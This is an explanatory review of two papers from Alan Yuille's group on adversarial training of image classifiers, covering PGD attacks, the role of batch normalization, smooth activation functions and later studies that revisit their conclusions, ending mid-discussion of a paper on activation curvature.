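# Adversarial Training at Scale and Smooth Adversarial Training: Two Papers from Alan Yuille's Group

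## Adversarial training and how the two papers measured it

Deep neural networks classify ordinary photographs very accurately but can fail on a photograph that someone has changed imperceptibly. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, reproduce a typical case in which a network correctly recognizes a king penguin, then labels the same picture a chihuahua after the attacker adds a faint pattern of noise. One of the main defences is adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

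Two papers from Alan Yuille's group at Johns Hopkins University examine what makes this defence work for large networks on a large dataset. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Cihang Xie and Yuille (2019) identified network depth and batch normalization, a layer that rescales features using the mean and variance of a batch of images, as factors. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020. Xie and Yuille then wrote *Smooth Adversarial Training* with Mingxing Tan, Boqing Gong and Quoc Le of Google, which identified the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's output, as a factor. They posted it as a preprint in June 2020, submitted it anonymously to ICLR 2021 and revised the preprint in July 2021.

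### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may change every pixel value by at most ε, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This limit is the perturbation budget. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, and the score rises by

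$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Reversing the signs pushes the score down. For three pixels with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and ε = 4, the score changes by 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.0.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a magnitude of only 0.001, an adversarial change of 4 to each value moves the score by 0.004 per value, or about 602 in total. Random noise of the same size, +4 or −4 at each value, mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 1.6. The adversarial pattern therefore has nearly 400 times the effect of the noise, though the noise is no less visible. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an image altered by an attack.

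Deep networks aren't linear, but a network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) is often roughly linear close to a given image, with the gradient of the loss acting as the weights. An attacker who has the network can compute that gradient with the same procedure used to train it.

### The objective and the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

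Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The inner maximization looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low despite that change. Xie and Yuille credit this form to Madry and colleagues (2018), who trained on adversarial images alone. Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), who developed adversarial training, had instead mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch and weighted the two losses equally. Much of the 2019 paper's argument about batch normalization depends on this difference.

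Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, written PGD-N when it takes N steps. One step, with step size α, is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big( x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)) \big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value and keeps only its sign, which shows whether raising that value would increase the loss. It then moves each value by α in the direction that increases the loss. Finally, the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge and keeps all values between 0 and 255. For example, with ε = 16 and α = 1, a pixel value that was originally 120 may range from 104 to 136. If it is now 136 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 137 and the projection returns it to 136.

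This version is untargeted, meaning that the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong class and takes steps that *lower* the loss for that class.

Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. Training with PGD-30 therefore takes roughly 31 such passes for every update of the parameters, compared with two for PGD-1 and one for ordinary training. This is a lot of computation at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs (here in 1,000 categories), and Xie and Yuille used 128 GPUs.

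### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Researchers report two numbers for a model of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The choice of attack matters because PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, and a stronger attack may lower it.

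Part of the reason is plain arithmetic. With ε = 16 and a step size of 1, ten steps can move a pixel value by at most 10, while a value that starts at one end of its allowed range needs 32 steps to reach the other. The rest comes from the shape of the loss, since the gradient changes as the image moves and a short attack follows only its first hints. Xie and Yuille tested their models with anything from 10 to 2,000 steps. Three of them, all using the 152-layer network ResNet-152, show how much can change (figures are percentages of test images classified correctly):

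| Training images | Attack in training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | PGD-5 | 78.6 | 41.5 | 17.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean and adversarial | PGD-10 | 78.4 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 28.8 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial only | PGD-10 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 50.9 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 36.8 |

The model in the middle row is more accurate than the one in the bottom row on clean images and under both of the weaker attacks, so someone who stopped testing at 20 steps would pick it. At 2,000 steps, its robust accuracy is less than a tenth of the bottom model's.

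This has misled people in practice. Adversarial logit pairing, a method from Kannan and colleagues (2018), adds a loss that encourages a network to give similar raw outputs for a clean image and its adversarial counterpart. When Xie and Yuille rebuilt it with the published settings, the model scored 38.1% against PGD-10 but only 2.1% against PGD-2000. Engstrom and colleagues had already independently measured 0%. The low accuracy was largely due to the attack used for training. With ResNet-152, training against PGD-30 instead of PGD-10 raised accuracy against PGD-2000 from 3.3% to 23.0%.

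A model has gradient masking when it appears robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Training against a weak attack can cause this. The loss falls if the network learns to classify the whole neighbourhood of an image correctly, but it also falls if the loss surface becomes so flat or irregular that a few gradient steps don't find an image that fools the network. The collapse in the top row is what one would expect in the second case. Randomness can also mask gradients. In 2018, Xie, Yuille and colleagues proposed defending networks by making small random changes to the input, and Yuille and Liu acknowledge that Athalye and colleagues got around the defence the same year.

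Running more steps and checking that the curve levels off, as it nearly does in the bottom row, is a good test for masking but not a sufficient one, because if the gradient is close to zero, 2,000 steps may get no further than ten. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to address this kind of problem. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, so a flat spot in one loss need not stop both. The third looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. The fourth tries out changes and observes the network's output, without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. The settings are fixed in advance, so researchers have less room to choose a test that favours their own defence. The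 2019 paper predates AutoAttack, so its robust accuracies are based on PGD.

### The two protocols

Both papers work mainly with ImageNet, but they set different tests.

| | Xie and Yuille | *Smooth Adversarial Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 |
| Perturbation budget | ε = 16 | ε = 4 |
| Attacker's goal | One wrong class, drawn at random | Any wrong class |
| Attack in training | PGD-30 | PGD-1 |
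| Attack in testing | PGD-2000 | PGD-200 |

Xie and Yuille used the larger budget and random targets from earlier ImageNet work so that their results could be compared with it. Their training attack starts from the clean image one time in five and otherwise from a random point within the budget. The test attack always starts from a random point. They trained every model for 110 epochs (passes through the training set) with the same recipe, because earlier papers had each used their own pipeline, which made it hard to tell what had made a model robust. The 2020 paper defines its attack as maximizing the loss on the correct label, which makes it untargeted. It uses a single attack step during training, so each experiment takes far less compute.

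The percentages in the two papers can't be compared, because the tests differ in ways that have opposite effects on difficulty, by amounts that depend on the model. The 2019 attacker's budget of 16 is four times the 2020 attacker's, and in the linear calculation above it moves the score four times as far. The larger budget makes the 2019 test much harder for the model. But the 2019 attacker must also make the model predict a class drawn at random from a thousand, which is usually very different from the right one. The 2020 attacker can settle for any wrong class, and ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, so the choice of target makes the 2020 test harder. The networks also differ in depth. From a robust accuracy of 40% under one protocol, we can't infer much about what the same model would score under the other.

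Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, because the test stays the same while one factor changes. But an effect found under one protocol may not carry over to another. For example, Xie and Yuille report that the problem they found with batch normalization does not appear at ε = 8.

### Yuille on adversarial attacks

In his essays, Yuille treats adversarial attacks as one of several weaknesses of deep networks, and not the worst. Yuille and Liu attribute them partly to the finite size of datasets. A training set contains an infinitesimal fraction of all possible images, infinitely many others lie arbitrarily close to the ones it contains, and a network will probably get some of those wrong. This explains why errors should exist near a training image. It explains less well why an attacker can find one near practically every test image, as in the top row of the first table. The way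 small changes add up seems a better explanation for that. Neither of the two experimental papers is designed to test the dataset explanation, since both look for causes in the network and the training recipe. Yuille and Liu also point out that any vision algorithm can be attacked, and that most others would be much easier to attack than deep networks.

Yuille and Liu consider over-sensitivity to context a more serious problem. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird, presumably because in its training data humans carry guitars and birds appear in jungles. Yuille and Liu see such failures, including adversarial attacks, as "early warning signs" of a combinatorial explosion, though not necessarily as deal-breakers. A graphics program with 13 settings for rendering a single object, each with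 1,000 possible values, can produce 10<sup>39</sup> different images, far more than any dataset could hold. Yuille and Liu doubt that deep networks in their current form can cope with this, and expect compositional models, which represent objects explicitly as structures of parts, to be part of the answer.

The same two authors published a shorter version, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, in The Gradient in 2019. They suggest looking at worst cases, as game theory does, because an average score may not mean much if no finite test set can represent the visual world. They would extend adversarial attacks beyond small pixel changes to include hiding part of an object or altering its physical properties, provided that a human observer's perception hardly changes. By that standard, robust accuracy as the two experimental papers measure it covers only a small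 part of the problem.

In *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) still say that minor perturbations fool networks because datasets are too small for the complexity of natural images. Yuille doubted in the 2018 essay that datasets could ever be large enough, but he and Kersten now see signs that, at least for some visual tasks, there is a critical dataset size beyond which algorithms work on almost all real-world images. They present foundation models, which are trained on enormous collections of images and then adapted to many tasks, as a way of addressing the problem, but they give no robust accuracy for any of these models.

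## Batch normalization when clean and adversarial images are mixed

Xie and Yuille found that a network became much more robust when they stopped training it on clean images. They traced the loss of robustness from clean images to batch normalization (BN) and proposed a remedy that works. Their explanation of why it works is now doubtful, because later researchers tested its parts separately and found that most of the benefit comes from a different half of the BN layer than the one Xie and Yuille credited.

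### Inside a BN layer

A convolutional network turns an image into channels, each of which records how strongly some feature appears at each position. A BN layer takes each value $x$ in a channel and computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \, \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

The layer computes the normalization statistics, the mean μ and standard deviation σ, from the data. The network learns the affine parameters, the scale γ and shift β, by gradient descent like its other weights. If μ = 4, σ = 2, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a value of 6 becomes 1 after normalization and 2 after the scale and shift.

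During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch, so its output for one image depends partly on the other images in the batch. These values are called batch statistics. At test time an image may arrive alone, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ accumulated during training, called running statistics.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, advised using BN to extend adversarial training to ImageNet. They found it important to mix clean and adversarial images in the same batch, and used 16 of each. The resulting network withstood one-step attacks but not iterative ones, the kind Xie and Yuille used. At ε = 16, an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class cut its accuracy to 1.5%.

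### Training with fewer clean images

The 2019 baseline followed the older practice of pairing every adversarial image in a batch with its clean original. It scored 20.9% against PGD-2000. Xie and Yuille then kept all the adversarial images and removed the clean ones a fifth at a time. With no clean images left, the score was 39.2%, a gain of 18.3 points. Their full results for ResNet-152 (in percent) are less tidy than that comparison suggests:

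| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 56.8 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 73.9 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 54.6 | 40.6 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| 0% | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 39.2 |

Against PGD-10, the fully mixed model scores 56.2%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained without clean images. Removing the clean images also lowers clean accuracy by 15.7 points. Accuracy against PGD-2000 initially falls as clean images are removed: the model that kept 60% of them scored 15.3%, well below the baseline. Part of this dip may be chance, since each setting has only one figure and no measure of variation between training runs. The dip appears only under the longest attacks, and the same model beats the baseline by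 almost five points against PGD-100.

The main reported gain is probably an underestimate, because the baseline was still losing accuracy when testing stopped. It lost 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, while the model trained on adversarial images alone lost 0.4.

Adversarial logit pairing, an alternative approach, raised the mixed model's accuracy under attack by only 2.1 points, to 23.0%. Removing the clean images from training improved it far more.

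The size of the effect also depends on the attack used in training. When Xie and Yuille trained with PGD-10 instead of PGD-30, the gap between the mixed model and the one trained on adversarial images alone grew from 18 points to almost 34, almost entirely because the mixed model got worse. Mixed training seems more prone to gradient masking.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, or domains. They cited earlier work showing that adversarial images produce noisier features inside a network and that classifiers can learn to tell the two kinds of image apart.

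They next argue that a batch normalization (BN) layer that receives both clean and adversarial images normalizes them with a single mean and standard deviation, which may suit neither. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial ones. An even mixture has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. After normalization, the clean values centre on about −0.5 and the adversarial values on about +0.5, when each group should centre on zero.

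If mixing the statistics is what reduces robustness, separating them should restore it without removing any clean images. To test this, Xie and Yuille used mixture BN, which they credit to a companion paper, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019). The network has separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images and shares all its other weights. They trained it on the full mixture. With the adversarial BN layers, it scored 38.3% against PGD-2000, within a percentage point of the model trained on adversarial images alone. With the clean BN layers, it reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above a network trained only on clean images.

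They also tried group normalization, which computes its statistics from groups of channels within one image, so no image affects how another is normalized. The mixed model then scored 39.0% against PGD-2000 with 67.5% clean accuracy, without any duplicated layers. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than mixture BN because only the normalization changed. They also plotted the running statistics of the two sets of BN layers for 20 randomly chosen channels. The values differed clearly and were larger for adversarial images.

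Xie and Yuille also studied the switch from batch to running statistics. In the model trained on adversarial images alone, the variances measured on single batches still differed from the running variances on some channels at the end of training. When they used the running statistics for the last 10 epochs of training, robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points to 42.2%. This change helped in all 12 settings they tried, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. These results are not very relevant to the two-domain hypothesis, since no BN layer in those settings received a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

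*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a milder version on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. It used running statistics only while generating the training attacks. Across six architectures, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose or fell by less than 0.4 points.

Xie and Yuille conceded some exceptions. At ε = 8, an ordinary BN network trained on the mixture stayed robust even under strong attacks. Other researchers had reported the same on small datasets, including CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille suggested that the clean and adversarial distributions are closer together in these cases, so a network can learn to represent both.

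### Statistics or affine parameters?

Mixture BN duplicates the whole batch normalization layer, so clean and adversarial images have separate affine parameters as well as separate normalization statistics. The 2019 experiment therefore can't show which of these restored the robustness.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) separated the effects of BN's statistics and affine parameters in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and an untargeted attack at ε = 4. With one set of BN layers, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training, while mixture BN kept it above 34%. A network with shared statistics but separate affine parameters did as well as mixture BN. They also tested group and layer normalization, which both normalize each image on its own. Both failed when the affine parameters were shared and recovered when they were separate.

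The failure of group normalization contradicts the 2019 result. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier paper's targeted attack, which is easier to withstand and could have hidden the weakness. That is plausible, but they also trained with a two-step attack, whereas Xie and Yuille used 30 steps, and short training attacks can ruin a mixed model by themselves.

Rebuffi and colleagues' most telling result comes from a vision transformer, which doesn't use BN. It splits an image into patches and processes them together with a classification token, an extra learned vector. When they trained one on mixed images, it got 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and batch statistics can't explain that collapse. They then gave the network two classification tokens, one for each kind of image, which added 768 parameters to 86 million. With the adversarial token, it reached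 49.87% robust accuracy, compared with 56.19% for a transformer trained on adversarial images alone.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, added the missing case, in which the statistics are separate and the affine parameters shared. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are robust accuracies in percent, using the adversarial branch wherever there are two:

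| Statistics | Affine parameters | PGD-10, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | PGD-10, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 49.75 | 7.03 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 51.33 | 46.19 | 31.67 | 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | 50.99 | 44.63 | 30.89 | 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 49.39 | 42.96 | 21.92 | 10.64 |

At ε = 16, a network with one ordinary BN scores 0.48% under AutoAttack. Using a separate scale and shift for clean and adversarial images, while still computing the statistics on both together, raises the score to 23.43%, as good as mixture BN. The paper reports 22.51% for mixture BN elsewhere, so differences of under a point mean little. Estimating statistics on a mixture therefore doesn't cause the loss of robustness here.

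In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues normalized adversarial images with statistics from clean images during training, and clean images with statistics from adversarial ones. Robust accuracy was practically unchanged at 22.40%, which suggests that using the wrong statistics does little harm.

Separate statistics do help, however. They raise robust accuracy from 0.48% to 10.64% at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 they come within about three points of mixture BN. One likely reason is visible if we rearrange the BN formula:

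$$\hat{x} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,x + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Two branches with different μ and σ scale and shift the same value differently, even when γ and β are the same. Separate statistics can therefore partly replace separate affine parameters, although training can't adjust them as freely. Zhang and colleagues say their results refute the earlier claims about statistics. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that separate statistics are unnecessary and, at the larger budget, not enough.

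The plot of running statistics is also flawed, because it compares two slightly different networks as well as two kinds of image. The features that reach a layer have already passed through earlier BN layers, whose affine parameters differ between the branches. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics by sending both kinds of image through the same branch, and the gap almost disappeared. They also swapped the recomputed statistics into the finished model. With the adversarial affine parameters, statistics from clean images gave 24.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the original statistics. With the clean affine parameters, robust accuracy was zero whether the statistics came from clean or adversarial images.

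They then compared adversarial changes with random noise of the same size, using a network trained on clean images. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6% and the attack lowered it to zero, yet both shifted the network's normalization statistics by about the same amount. Whatever makes an adversarial image so damaging therefore barely affects the means and variances that BN measures. But these are crude summaries, so the result does not prove that clean and adversarial images share a distribution, and the evidence that classifiers can tell them apart still stands.

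The conceded exceptions, where one BN was supposed to be enough, also look weaker. In one of them, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the network scores 49.75% against PGD-10 but only 7.03% against AutoAttack. The ImageNet collapse that Rebuffi and colleagues observed came at an even smaller budget, ε = 4. The easy cases seem to have had the same problem all along, undetected because the attacks were too weak.

### The two-task hypothesis

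Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives a network two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, which conflict unless some parameters are specific to each. They kept one BN and used two final classifiers instead. The adversarial classifier scored 16.50% under AutoAttack at ε = 16, lower than mixture BN but far above 0.48%. The two classification tokens used by Rebuffi and colleagues are also consistent with this explanation.

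The conflict can also be reduced without separate parameters. When Zhang and colleagues added a loss that penalizes differences between the network's predictions for clean and adversarial images, a single-BN model scored 23.60% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, still above the 61.84% of mixture BN's adversarial branch. This is in some tension with the 2019 result for logit pairing, a very similar method that gained only two points. The datasets and exact penalties differ, and none of these papers compares the two methods directly.

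The two-task hypothesis is a rather loose explanation. It doesn't predict which parameters have to be separate, or how many, and almost any successful two-branch design would support it. It also doesn't rule out the view that clean and adversarial images are two domains. Rebuffi and colleagues still describe them that way, and borrow their method from work on training one network for several domains. The original hypothesis has failed only in its specific claim that mixed normalization statistics cause the loss of robustness.

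### Choosing a branch at test time

Whichever explanation is right, Mixture BN is hard to use in practice because the correct branch depends on whether an image is clean or adversarial, which is unknown at test time. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 8, the clean branch has 94.91% clean accuracy and 0.10% robust accuracy, while the adversarial branch has 82.77% and 46.19%. A detector could pick the branch, but an attacker could then attack the detector.

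Xie and colleagues designed the two sets of BN layers for AdvProp, which avoids the problem because it aims for better ordinary accuracy instead of robustness to attacks. It uses adversarial images as extra training data, then discards the adversarial BN layers and always uses the clean ones. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.4 points and ResNet-152 by 0.8, while mixed training with ordinary BN lowered them by 3.2 and 2.0. It raised EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Mixed training with ordinary BN already reached 85.1% on that network, so separate layers added very little on standard test images. They helped more on a set of unusually difficult photographs, raising accuracy from 40.4% to 44.7%.

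Xie and colleagues also found that the gap in clean accuracy between the two branches shrinks as networks get larger, from 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet to 1.9 in EfficientNet-B7. They took this as a sign that large networks represent the two domains more similarly. But the branches also differ in their affine parameters, so the gap doesn't measure that similarity alone. The accuracy gain doesn't depend on BN, since Rebuffi and colleagues got a similar gain, 0.92 points, from the two tokens in their transformer.

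At test time, a weighted average of the two tokens also gives a single network that can be set anywhere between high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The user still has to accept a trade-off, but no longer has to guess whether each image is clean or adversarial.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, accept the two-domain account and remove BN entirely. Their method, NoFrost, trains a residual network that keeps its signals stable by standardizing its weights instead of its features. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 8, it reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 22.45% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for mixed training with BN.

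Under AutoAttack the scores were 9.36% and 6.23%, so most of the advantage in robustness disappears. These figures come from a fast version that uses only two of the four attacks, and the full version could only lower them. Rebuffi and colleagues also note that removing BN hurts robustness against stronger attacks. The advantage in clean accuracy may be partly due to a poor baseline. Mixed training with BN lowered clean accuracy by almost 17 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments but by less than one point in Xie and Yuille's, though the attacks were different.

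More recently, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, used separate BN layers only during training, a method they call split BN. At test time they use the adversarial BN layers for every image. To keep clean accuracy high with those layers, they add a loss that pulls the features of an adversarial image towards those of its clean original, without pulling the clean features towards the adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their ResNet-18 reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77% and 42.42% for ordinary adversarial training.

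Waseda and colleagues tested split BN by adding it to a simpler version of their method, in which the pull works in both directions. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.50% to 47.96% with ResNet-18 and from 41.17% to 47.31% with a wider network. They attribute the gains to separate statistics, but split BN also separates the affine parameters, so their test has the same ambiguity as the 2019 test. The shared-BN version didn't collapse, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a loss tying the two outputs together can protect a single-BN model.

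## Smooth activation functions in place of ReLU

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that ReLU, the most common activation function, makes adversarial training less effective because its slope jumps at zero. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to as much as 42.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. A later test with AutoAttack supports a gain of about this size. On smaller datasets, smooth functions help only sometimes, and it isn't clear that the jump in slope causes ReLU's lower robustness.

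### The functions and their slopes

ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie and colleagues call a function smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere, so ReLU is not smooth. In the table, $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution, and α now stands for a number that sets a function's shape.

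| Function | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0 if $x<0$, 1 if $x>0$ |
| Parametric softplus | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$ | $s(\alpha x)$ |
| SiLU | $x\,s(x)$ | $s(x)\,[1+x(1-s(x))]$ |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\Phi(x)+x\,\varphi(x)$ |
| ELU | $\alpha(e^{x}-1)$ if $x<0$, $x$ if $x\ge 0$ | $\alpha e^{x}$ if $x<0$, 1 if $x>0$ |
| CELU | $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$ if $x<0$, $x$ if $x\ge 0$ | $e^{x/\alpha}$ if $x<0$, 1 if $x\ge 0$ |
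| SmoothReLU | 0 if $x<0$, $x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha x+1)$ if $x\ge 0$ | 0 if $x<0$, $\frac{\alpha x}{1+\alpha x}$ if $x\ge 0$ |

Ordinary softplus is parametric softplus with α = 1. ELU is smooth only when α = 1, because its slope just below zero is α and its slope just above is 1. CELU rescales ELU so that these two slopes match for every α.

Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights, so poor gradients can harm both. If the input to a unit is −0.01, ReLU's slope is 0 and the unit contributes nothing to the gradient, although a tiny change to the image could switch it on. Parametric softplus with α = 10 has a slope of 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at +0.01, so the unit contributes on both sides of zero. This may matter more than usual because Xie and colleagues trained with a single-step attack, which has no later step to correct a bad direction.

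### Changing only the gradients

To test this idea, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and used the slope of parametric softplus (α = 10) in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The finished model is still an ordinary ReLU network, so any improvement must come from better training. They made the change for the attack, for the weight updates, and for both (ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent):

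| Softplus gradients used for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| The attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| The weight updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Better gradients for the attack raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy, as one would expect from harder training examples. Xie and colleagues checked that these gradients made the attack stronger. Using softplus gradients in a one-step attack lowered the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9%. The effect was smaller on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 48.7% to 48.0%.

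Smoothing the gradients used for weight updates accounts for more of the gain. It improved both clean and robust accuracy and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. In ordinary training, it raised clean accuracy slightly, from 76.8% to 77.0%.

Xie and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit with ReLU's gradients by using more computation. A second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. Doubling training to 200 epochs lowered the training loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. They concluded that more attack steps can partly make up for ReLU's poor gradients in the attack, but that longer training can't make up for them in the weight updates.

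### Replacing ReLU entirely

Using parametric softplus in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, 5.7 points above ReLU. Changing only the gradients had already produced about two-thirds of that gain. The other smooth functions did better, and SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy.

Most of these functions also differ from ReLU by giving a nonzero output for negative inputs. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to remove that difference. Like ReLU, it outputs zero for negative inputs, and it curves only for positive ones. It scored 40.3%, so a nonzero output for negative inputs isn't necessary for a large gain.

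Their other control compares ELU and CELU. Both score 41.1% at α = 1, where they are the same function. As α increases, ELU develops a jump in slope and CELU does not:

| α | Jump in ELU's slope | Change for ELU | Change for CELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | −6.2 | −0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −7.9 | −0.5 |

At α = 2, ELU's slope jumps by as much at zero as ReLU's, and its robust accuracy is almost the same (33.2% against 33.0%). However, the larger α also raises ELU's slope just below zero to 2, so the function magnifies small changes to its input there, while CELU's slope never exceeds 1. ELU's losses also grow gradually, so if the jump causes them, its size matters and not just whether the slope is continuous. With a jump of 0.2, ELU loses 0.3 points, no more than CELU loses at α = 1.4 with no jump.

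### AutoAttack on ImageNet

The ImageNet scores in the paper come from PGD alone, and Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack only on CIFAR-10. They also checked for gradient masking. The SiLU network's accuracy levelled off as they added attack steps, from 48.7% at 5 steps to 43.7% at 10, 42.7% at 50 and 42.3% at 200. With a budget of ε = 16, the attack defeated the network completely. Both results are evidence against gradient masking, but a stronger set of attacks could still have lowered the ReLU and SiLU scores by different amounts.

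The gap between ReLU and a smooth function survives AutoAttack, as Bai, Mei and colleagues found in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same budget and a one-step attack, and compared ReLU with GELU:

| Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |

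GELU's gain is 8.0 points under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack. The gain should have been smaller under AutoAttack if GELU had only made the PGD attack less effective. Bai and colleagues did not test SiLU, so we can't tell from their results how much of its 42.3% would remain under AutoAttack.

Their main question was whether vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. A transformer of similar size, which uses GELU by default, scored 35.50% under AutoAttack, so changing one function in ResNet-50 closed the gap. Using the transformer's optimizer made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and using its strong data augmentation made the training unstable. Xie and Yuille co-wrote the paper, so this is a stronger test of their result but not an independent one.

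### Continuity or low curvature?

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) argues instead that what matters is an activation function's curvature, defined as the largest value of its second derivative. A smooth function can still bend sharply. For functions with a kink, the paper uses the size of the jump in slope as an approximate curvature.

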